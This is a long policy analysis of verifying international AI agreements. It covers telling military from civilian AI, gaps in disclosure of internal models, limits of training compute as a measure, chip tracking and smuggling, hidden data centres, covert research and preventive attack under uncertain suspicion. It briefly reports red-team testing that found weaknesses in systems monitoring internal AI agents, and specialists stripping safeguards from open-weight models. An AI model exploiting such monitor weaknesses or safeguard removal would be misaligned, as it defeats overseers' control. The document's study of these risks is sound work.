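Rockets and missile silos both belong in the top left, but rockets started out on the right. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, which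 made SALT I possible. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the weapons had also become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. A 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed this to differences in the rockets and their launch facilities.

In biotechnology, by contrast, weapons work is hard to identify because the organisms are microscopic and the equipment, like the fermenter in Daley's example, also has peaceful uses. Until the early 1950s the field had few uses, so inspections would have exposed little beyond weapons work. As it spread through medicine and industry, inspections began to threaten trade secrets. States did ban biological weapons in 1972, but without inspections, so Vaynman and Volpe count the case as only moderate support for their theory.

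Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. Software that plans delivery routes can also help plan an attack, and any sign of its purpose may lie deep in the code. Armies and companies are adopting AI for many tasks, so an inspector who examined a system closely enough to establish its purpose could learn about other weapons and products. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for this reason. They would rather have leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable.

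The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than the name suggests. Vaynman and Volpe left AI out of their 29 cases because they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as mainly that kind of technology. Only five cases fell into the dead zone. Of those, biology produced a treaty, and motor vehicles show no sign of a serious attempt at limits, so the pattern rests on the failures to limit cyber weapons, drones and space technology.

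The strength of Vaynman and Volpe's argument also depends on what an agreement would limit. It is more convincing against a ban on military AI than against a cap on the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors enforcing a ban that allowed civilian AI would have to tell the two apart, which is the hardest part of detection. Under a cap, they would only need to measure how much computing had taken place. That would still be harder than detecting warships, which are visible from outside, and the host would still worry about what inspectors might learn in its data centres.

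### The gap between internal and released models

In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe assumed that AI breakthroughs would stay fairly visible because companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise their successes. They added that this openness could help conceal military work. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports their assumption about visibility.

The American developer Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development. Before releasing the model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and disclosed a large advance in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) treats this as evidence that developers can report on unreleased models without much difficulty. Anthropic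 also reported that Mythos had made its staff four times as productive on average.

A foreign government could read all this, but it could not repeat the tests without access to the model. It also had to take the productivity figure on trust, although a fourfold gain would matter a great deal if it applied to the people building the next model. Anthropic chose to publish this information, and another company could have kept using such a model without disclosing it.

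Outsiders also have little basis for estimating how much computing went into a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and such secrecy has since become common among American developers. Without those figures, an analyst has to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the length of the run. Suppose the analyst can establish only that a developer used 50,000 to 100,000 chips of a known type for 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 45% of their rated speed. The highest estimate would be six times the lowest. An agreement that capped training compute could not rely on such imprecise estimates.

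Most of what the public learns comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model's test results, risks and safeguards. These sometimes mention how a company uses its own models. OpenAI has disclosed, for example, that its researchers used Codex, its programming system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to report much more, including how long internal models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models. They also propose reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Details that might help competitors would go only to regulators or trusted auditors.

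Laws have begun to require some of this reporting. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

- California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. The summaries are confidential and omit the underlying test data, and nobody independently checks them.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar reporting rules. It also makes developers register, so the state will at least know which companies to ask.
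- The European Union's code of practice requires a detailed report when a developer puts a model on the market. For models used only internally, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures.
- A bill in the United States Congress would let federal officials demand code and model weights, but they would have to know which company to investigate, and the penalties would apply only to released models.

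China can learn little about American development from these laws, since the most useful reports are confidential. The laws could still help indirectly, because a government must know what models its own companies are using before it can make an accurate declaration about them to a rival, and quarterly reports would give it information to declare.

Independent testers can find problems that a company's documents leave out. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have also examined unreleased versions of the filters Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. But all of these testers came from friendly institutions, and the companies could decide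 whom to admit.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

The United States approved the Minuteman missile programme in 1958, put its first missiles on alert in 1962 and finished deploying 1,000 of them in 1967. A Soviet analyst who received a correct count each January would have had a reasonable picture of the force all year.

AI has moved much faster, at least in the resources that developers put into it. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models available in early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much computing to train as the largest models of 2010. That is more than a fourfold increase each year, or a doubling about every five and a half months. If that pace continued, the largest training run could grow by nearly half even between one quarterly report and the next.

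This is an average over about 15 years, starting from a very low base. Growth may have been faster or slower recently, and it may slow as chips and electricity become scarce. The figure also measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, which is harder to track. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That finding is already old, and it depends on the tests chosen. Charnock and colleagues warn that some of the most relevant benchmarks are hard to run reliably, and that the strongest models may soon score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

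Some parts of an AI programme change slowly enough to be declared once a year. A large data centre takes many months to build and cannot move, so a declaration of sites and electricity supplies would stay roughly correct for a while. A declaration of models would go out of date sooner because, as Kwon and Casper point out, internal systems have no release dates to keep to, and a company can continuously retrain them or connect them to other systems. New START dealt with a milder form of this problem by adding notifications to its twice-yearly exchange of data. An equivalent for AI might require notice before a large training run begins, or when a developer starts using a much stronger model internally.

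Faster science could make other weapons harder to plan for. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States would still be waiting to deploy the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, and detection technology would already be 50 years ahead of what its designers had expected at the end of the boat's life. The tenfold figure is an assumption rather than a forecast, and it comes from a company that sells AI. Still, the example shows why a government might worry about a rival's research models even if the rival never put them in a weapon.

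### Why training compute is becoming a weaker measure

Training compute appeals to arms controllers because it depends on chips and electricity, which outsiders can partly observe. But it is becoming a less useful guide to capability.

Outsiders cannot be certain how fast training methods are improving, because companies keep many of their best methods secret. Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every year. After three years, a run just under the limit would produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement was signed. The treaty could lower the limit on a schedule, but negotiators could not be sure the schedule was right without knowing the true rate of improvement.

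Further training can add a great deal of ability with little extra compute. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had made by training its existing model V3 through trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This training raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students from about 16% to more than 70% and, by the company's own figures, took less than 5% of the chip time that V3 had needed. An inspector who recorded only V3's original training run could not have told the two models apart. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is known as distillation. The small model's own training compute then understates the compute that contributed to its abilities.

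The third reason is that a model's ability now depends on how much computing power its owner uses to run it. In autumn 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, and they immediately got better results on many hard problems. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to know what a model can do, since many tasks it fails with little reasoning become possible with more.

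If a model solves a certain programming problem in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model cannot solve it. A developer who runs 50 independent attempts, with software that can recognise a correct solution, has a 92% chance of success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, and many tasks have no automatic check, so the gain is often smaller. Still, a government with many chips can get better results from a model than a rival would expect from testing it on a modest budget.

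Training compute is still a useful measure. If two developers have the same improved methods, the one with ten times as many chips should still be ahead. But observers can learn less than they used to from the size of a single training run. The total number of chips a country can put to work is more informative, because it also limits further training and everyday use. Charnock and colleagues likewise want to know how developers divide their computing between internal and public models, arguing that heavy use can raise a model's effective capability far above what its training suggests.

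### American and Chinese developers

Outsiders learn about American and Chinese AI developers in different ways. American companies publish long system cards, face questions from legislators and journalists, and increasingly report to state governments, but most keep the weights of their strongest models private. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of powerful models.

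Open weights give a foreign government evidence that it can check for itself. Its specialists can determine the model's exact size and design, test it with as much computing as they like, and remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. They can also check some of the developer's claims. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and that training took 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.8 million chip-hours. A common way to estimate the computation used in training is to multiply the first two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Dividing that by the reported chip-hours gives an average of roughly a third of the chips' rated speed in a standard number format, which is plausible.

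The calculation shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. Outsiders can confirm the model's size from its weights, but not the amount of text used in training or the number of chips. DeepSeek also said that its figure for chip time left out earlier research and experiments, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the company's whole programme. The company could also have a stronger model that it has not published. Nobody outside the companies can say whether American or Chinese developers hold back their best models for longer. The 2% gap that Abiri cites would understate the American lead if American developers do, and overstate it if Chinese developers do.

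Chinese law has a gap much like the one in Western rules. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register them with the authorities, who publish lists of approved services. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Foreign analysts can therefore learn from the lists which services have reached the market, but not which models a company uses internally.

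Military programmes are harder to follow, though the United States publishes more about its own. Fujimoto and Benz draw on open documents to describe the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across its forces, using AI to sort incoming information and speed up decisions. The plan would also bring in the systems for commanding nuclear forces. American government auditors reported in 2025 that the Pentagon still needed a framework to guide its spending on the project and measure progress. Several arms companies have announced partnerships with developers of frontier models. A Chinese analyst can thus learn from these public sources what the Pentagon wants to build, who is helping and where the work is going badly, but not how well the systems perform.

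China publishes no comparable audits of its armed forces. Foreign analysts depend more on military journals, some purchasing notices, and the equipment China shows at parades and exhibitions. These sources can reveal what officers are interested in, but officers may be interested in a technology years before it enters service, or the armed forces may already have something better that they have not shown.

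Open weights make military work harder to trace in either country, because an army can adapt a published model on its own computers without telling the developer. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese army described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built from a model published by the American company Meta. Outsiders learned of the tool from the researchers' own paper.

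## Could a large AI programme be kept secret from a rival?

A government would struggle to hide a hundred thousand AI chips at one site for long, but it might hide a few thousand for years. Those few thousand matter more if a state needs little computing to break an agreement, and the number of chips it needs falls as chips and training methods improve.

### Two weapons programmes that stayed hidden

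The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work it had promised to stop. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medicines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States said the next year that it suspected a violation, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

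Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the declared fuel. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. One of its methods used large electromagnets. The Americans had used this technique in the 1940s and dropped it as wasteful, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. Iraq's defeat in 1991 ended the secrecy. The United Nations gave inspectors broad rights of access, a defector described the enrichment work, and in June an inspection team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

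The IAEA changed its practice after this failure. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites. Inspectors started wiping surfaces for dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal what went on in a building. The Additional Protocol of 1997 provided for wider access. Biological weapons inspectors never gained comparable access. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits lapsed within a few years without reaching Russia's military sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

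Routine inspection found neither the Soviet nor the Iraqi programme. An accident and a defector exposed the Soviet one, and Iraq's came to light through a lost war and a defector. Governments can also wrongly conclude that a rival has hidden weapons, as American and British leaders did about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. A hidden AI programme would look more like the Soviet case, since it could sit inside an industry that has ordinary reasons to own the same equipment. Computing also leaves no residue that inspectors could sample, but it does need chips, which somebody has to make, sell and deliver.

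### Counting the chips

In chip accounting, inspectors start from the number of chips that factories have produced, subtract those they can find in declared data centres, and look for the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require sales records for the previous few years from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, server makers such as Dell, and their distributors.

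New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three companies make the high-speed memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to its data centre. If that worked, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. But China is building its own chip industry, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how each country would check the other's enforcement.

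A chip could also help show where it is by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each answer shows roughly how far away the chip is. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a present-day chip and use it to fake the answers.

Even a good count leaves room for a large programme. Suppose a state owns a million AI chips and inspectors know the total to within 5%. As many as 50,000 chips could then be missing without anyone being able to tell. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, the missing chips could do this much in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

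50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 50 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, and about eight times what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4. It is roughly a third of the usual estimate for Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in 2025. The hidden programme would therefore trail the largest developers, but it could train a model far bigger than any that existed when GPT-4 appeared. The 5% is an upper limit, because some missing chips will be broken, in transit or wrongly recorded, and the rest are useful for one large training run only if somebody collects, powers and connects them.

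The real accounts are about as uncertain as this example. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work could identify the owners of all but about a million chips, again close to 5% of the total.

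Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has publicly located data centres that hold only about 15% of the total. It looked for the biggest sites and used only open sources, so a government with spies, better satellites and access to company records should do much better, though nobody outside those governments knows how much better.

### Chips that have already gone missing

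Smuggling shows how many chips can get past export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

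Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the cases in American indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and multiplied by how many each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

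The two estimates agree, which is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because both rest on guesses about how much investigators miss. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a central figure of 25%, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It admits that the evidence doesn't let it choose confidently between the two ends of that range.

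Two cases dominate the list. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The second involves counting chips, much like the worked example. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving some 50,000 missing. The gap does not establish that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI allowed that none may have.

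These figures suggest that nobody now has an accurate count of China's chips. They are weaker evidence that a state could hide an AI programme, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers through a commercial market, and some may be in data centres that foreign analysts already know about. Reselling the chips within China is legal, so Beijing may have a fair idea of where they are even if Washington does not. A joint agreement would make available Chinese sales and customs records that American investigators now lack. China would then have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that American law had barred it from buying, and it would probably want an amnesty for the buyers first.

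### Looking for the buildings

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts must remove 10 megawatts of heat. Cooling equipment is therefore the best visual clue. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units and fans on satellite photographs to estimate a site's power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. They confirm the details with building permits and company documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy. Infrared images can add evidence of heat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining them with inspections of suspicious sites.

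All these clues are weaker at smaller sites. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of four facility sizes and adds how much training each could do in 100 days at the rate in the worked example.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large water-cooled plant | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
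| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

A 10,000-chip facility needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility a tenth of the size would not stand out in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below that, the smallest of which drew half a megawatt. With so few small sites, the result is at best suggestive evidence that the program fails at small sizes.

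Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night, unlike offices or shops. But cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, paper mills and cold stores have flat demand too. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites in 2024, and researchers estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts. The records would therefore give an inspector a list of candidates to visit, if the suspected state's power companies supplied honest figures. The draft treaty suggests that governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

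Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They do not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### When the forbidden amount shrinks

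Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a limit above which training would be illegal. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft treaty at 10²⁴. At the rate in the worked example, a state would need about 290,000 chips to pass the highest limit in 100 days, and would have great trouble concealing them. Passing 10²⁵ in the same time would take about 2,900 chips, and passing 10²⁴ only 290. No satellite could pick out a building with 290 chips. Breaches of the strictest limit would therefore be the hardest to detect, which is presumably why MIRI's draft also requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

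A treaty with a high limit would avoid the problem only for a short time. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Suppose better training methods also halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, as in the earlier example of a fixed limit. Together, these trends would cut the power needed by a factor of 3.2 a year, or about ten in two years. A capability that now takes a 10-megawatt site would then take a 1-megawatt one, small enough to pass for a hospital. Chip tracking could slow this down by keeping newer chips away from the hidden site. With only the gains from better methods, the same tenfold fall would take a little over three years.

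Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping new chips from escaping control, preventing misuse of controlled chips, and finding chips outside control. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the forbidden amount shrinks. Inspectors would have to sort through a growing number of ordinary buildings to find hidden chips, whereas the other two jobs concern chips they already know about.

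### People who know

Few of the clues that exposed Iraq and the Soviet Union came from buildings. They came from people, and an AI programme needs people who are hard to replace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the researchers able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. His paper asks how governments could enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research, as well as on large training runs, and catalogues 28 mechanisms that might help. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five to the use of chips already under monitoring, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The remaining eight concern covert projects:

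- secure and well-rewarded channels for whistleblowers
- intelligence on organisations and people already under suspicion
- intelligence to find projects that nobody yet suspects
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public orders from leaders that nobody may take part in secret work
- polygraphs and other lie detection
- sting operations against people willing to join or supply a secret project

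Scher ranked verification methods by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective against covert projects. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring, chip rentals and payments, and suppliers of specialised data-centre parts could report odd orders. For whistleblowers, Scher points to the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants on a state programme would need more than money, so he also suggests asylum for them and their families.

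Some of the other entries look weaker. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their own staff, but scientists have not shown that the tests screen people reliably. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for international search warrants, since it lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but no government has ever used that right.

Large projects should leak more than small ones because more people know the secret. If each member of staff independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% for a project of 50 people and 99% for a project of 500. But this calculation can overstate the risk. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet for 17 years after the convention banning such weapons, no senior insider reached the West with a full account. Fear, secrecy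 rules and the belief that the other side was also cheating kept people quiet, and could do the same in a secret AI programme in either country.

Research also needs far less equipment than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the improvements using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want to test its best ideas at scale. If it used a monitored data centre for these tests, inspectors who reviewed training code there might notice an unfamiliar method.

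### How much an empty search should reassure

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret programme. It carries out three searches and finds nothing. Each search had a 40% chance of finding a programme if one existed, and no chance of raising a false alarm.

If the searches fail independently, a real programme would escape all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The government should then revise its suspicion to

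(0.10 × 0.216) ÷ (0.10 × 0.216 + 0.90) ≈ 2.3%

If whatever defeats one search also defeats the others, the second and third searches add nothing. The programme still has a 60% chance of escaping detection, and finding nothing lowers suspicion only to 0.06 ÷ 0.96, or about 6%.

In practice, different ways of searching for a secret programme are only partly independent. Satellite photographs, infrared images and electricity records could all miss a small site, because all three depend on how much power it uses. A defector's report or a gap in sales records does not. A government therefore gains more by adding a different kind of evidence than by repeating a search. The IAEA visited Tuwaitha in Iraq repeatedly but missed the country's secret nuclear work, because each visit covered only what Iraq had declared.

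The conclusion also depends on how strongly a government suspected a secret programme before the searches. If it initially put the probability at 50%, it would still put it at about 18% after three independent searches found nothing, and at 37.5% if the three searches would all miss it for the same reason. Two officials with different initial suspicions could therefore read the same reports and reasonably disagree about whether to keep restraining their own side.

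On the same figures, a state that cheated would have a 78% chance of being caught by three independent searches, but only a 40% chance if the searches fail together. The 78% chance would exceed the two-in-three chance that favoured restraint in the opening worked example, as long as the searches found the programme early, while the 40% chance would barely exceed the one-in-three minimum.

### The confident and the sceptical case

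The most confident estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. It thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, reports *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of the chips are in enormous data centres, and customer records would lead to the rest. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) find that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Much of that effort would go into equipment for monitoring data centres, so the finding is stronger for sites that inspectors know about than for secret ones.

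Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably detect secret data centres, even the worrying ones. A developer might spread a training run over several sites, and about 500 existing data centres already have more than 10 megawatts of power, so a secret cluster could be set up without a new building or power line. They consider electricity use too weak an indicator and would rather track the chips. Scher, writing alone a year later, still calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a ban on research.

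The two camps disagree mainly about what hidden chips could do, and less about how many would stay hidden. Even if inspectors found 98.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain, enough to perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The AI Futures Project accepts that a cheater would keep some chips, but argues that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself, and that the agreement should have served its purpose by then.

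That answer rests on a guess about how much computing speeds up research. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing would make this rapid improvement about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held down to 1.5% of the world's chips, a hidden project would be about 26 times slower than one with all of them (range roughly 10 to 44). Progress that took the full-size project six months would take the hidden one about 13 years, or as few as five. The team says that its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The estimate also leaves out what the hidden project could gain by copying methods or whole models from the declared ones.

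On the evidence so far, a state probably couldn't hide a programme that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in a few places, but it could probably hide one that needs a few thousand. The 98.5% figure looks optimistic for a chip count that began tomorrow, because estimates of the number smuggled into China alone differ by more than a million. An agreement that started tracking new chips early would make detection more likely each year, as old chips wore out and made up a smaller share of the total.

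Automating AI research could undo part of that gain. At present a secret project needs both chips and skilled researchers, so an investigator can look for either. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A project that needed only a handful of people would have few potential defectors, so investigators would have to look for the chips instead.

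## What does suspicion of a hidden programme lead states to do?

A government that suspects a rival of running a secret AI programme can act without proof. It can keep watching, speed up its own work, or launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Such an attack may look worthwhile even when the programme probably doesn't exist.

### Attacking on suspicion

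Scholars of war often explained preventive attacks by economic growth, since a state that expects a fast-growing neighbour to overtake it may prefer to fight now. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come instead from military investments such as a nuclear weapons programme. A state chooses whether to make such an investment, so the threat of attack can deter it. If everyone could see the work begin, the state would expect an attack and would not start, and there would be no war. If it can hide the work, it may hope to reveal the weapon once it is too late to stop. Its adversaries know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

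A simplified version of the adversary's decision fits on one line. Let *q* be the probability that the hidden programme exists, *L* the loss it would bring and *C* the cost of attacking. If an attack would certainly stop the programme, it pays when

*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the loss is 100 and the cost is 20. Attack then pays once suspicion exceeds 20%. The government starts at 10%, so it waits. Then its intelligence service reports a warning sign, perhaps a large order for cooling equipment that nobody can explain. Such a sign appears in 80% of cases where there is a secret programme, and in 20% of innocent cases. Out of 100 similar situations, the government should expect the following:

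| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret programme** | 8 | 2 |
| **No secret programme** | 18 | 72 |

The sign appears 26 times, and in eight of those cases there is a programme. Seeing the sign therefore raises the government's estimate of the probability of a programme to 8/26, or about 31%. The government attacks, though in about 69% of these cases there is no programme.

By the government's own accounting, attacking every time it sees the sign is still the sensible policy. It would lose 520 from the 26 attacks and 200 from the two programmes it missed, for a total of 720. If it never attacked, it would lose 1,000 from the ten programmes. These totals leave out the harm to the 18 states it would attack for nothing, and any retaliation by them.

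More searching could prevent the attack. If each search has a 40% chance of finding a real programme, as in the earlier example, one search that finds nothing would lower the government's suspicion from 31% to 21%, which is still just enough for it to attack. A second, independent search that also finds nothing would lower it to 14%, and the government would not attack.

The rival will anticipate all this. If it always built a secret programme, its adversary would always attack, and the rival would gain nothing. If it never built one, its adversary would have no reason to attack, and a secret programme would then be safe. In the stable outcome, therefore, the rival builds just often enough to keep its adversary's suspicion at the threshold, and the adversary attacks some of the time. With a threshold of 20%, four in five of those attacks would hit a state that had built nothing. If a better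 weapon halved the adversary's expected losses from attacking, the threshold would fall to 10%, and nine in ten attacks would hit such a state. Debs and Monteiro also conclude, from a fuller model, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They based the nuclear judgement partly on Iraq's order for high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. Like the warning sign in the example, the tubes could turn up with or without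 a programme.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They made more than 700 inspections and found neither weapons stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the invading powers had sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles left.

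The inspectors' failure to find anything should have lowered American suspicion but did so very little, partly because officials remembered how much inspectors had missed before 1991. An official who believes that inspectors cannot find a programme learns nothing when they fail to find one. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt because, according to the Iraq Survey Group, he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

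American leaders also had a low threshold for attack. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were certain. In the model, that makes sense only if the loss would be at least 100 times the cost of acting. The administration also underestimated the cost of war. The White House budget director expected it to be $50 billion to $60 billion, but by 2014 Congress had provided more than $800 billion. In the worked example, a tenfold error would put the true cost of attacking at 200, twice the loss it was supposed to prevent, so no amount of suspicion would have justified it.

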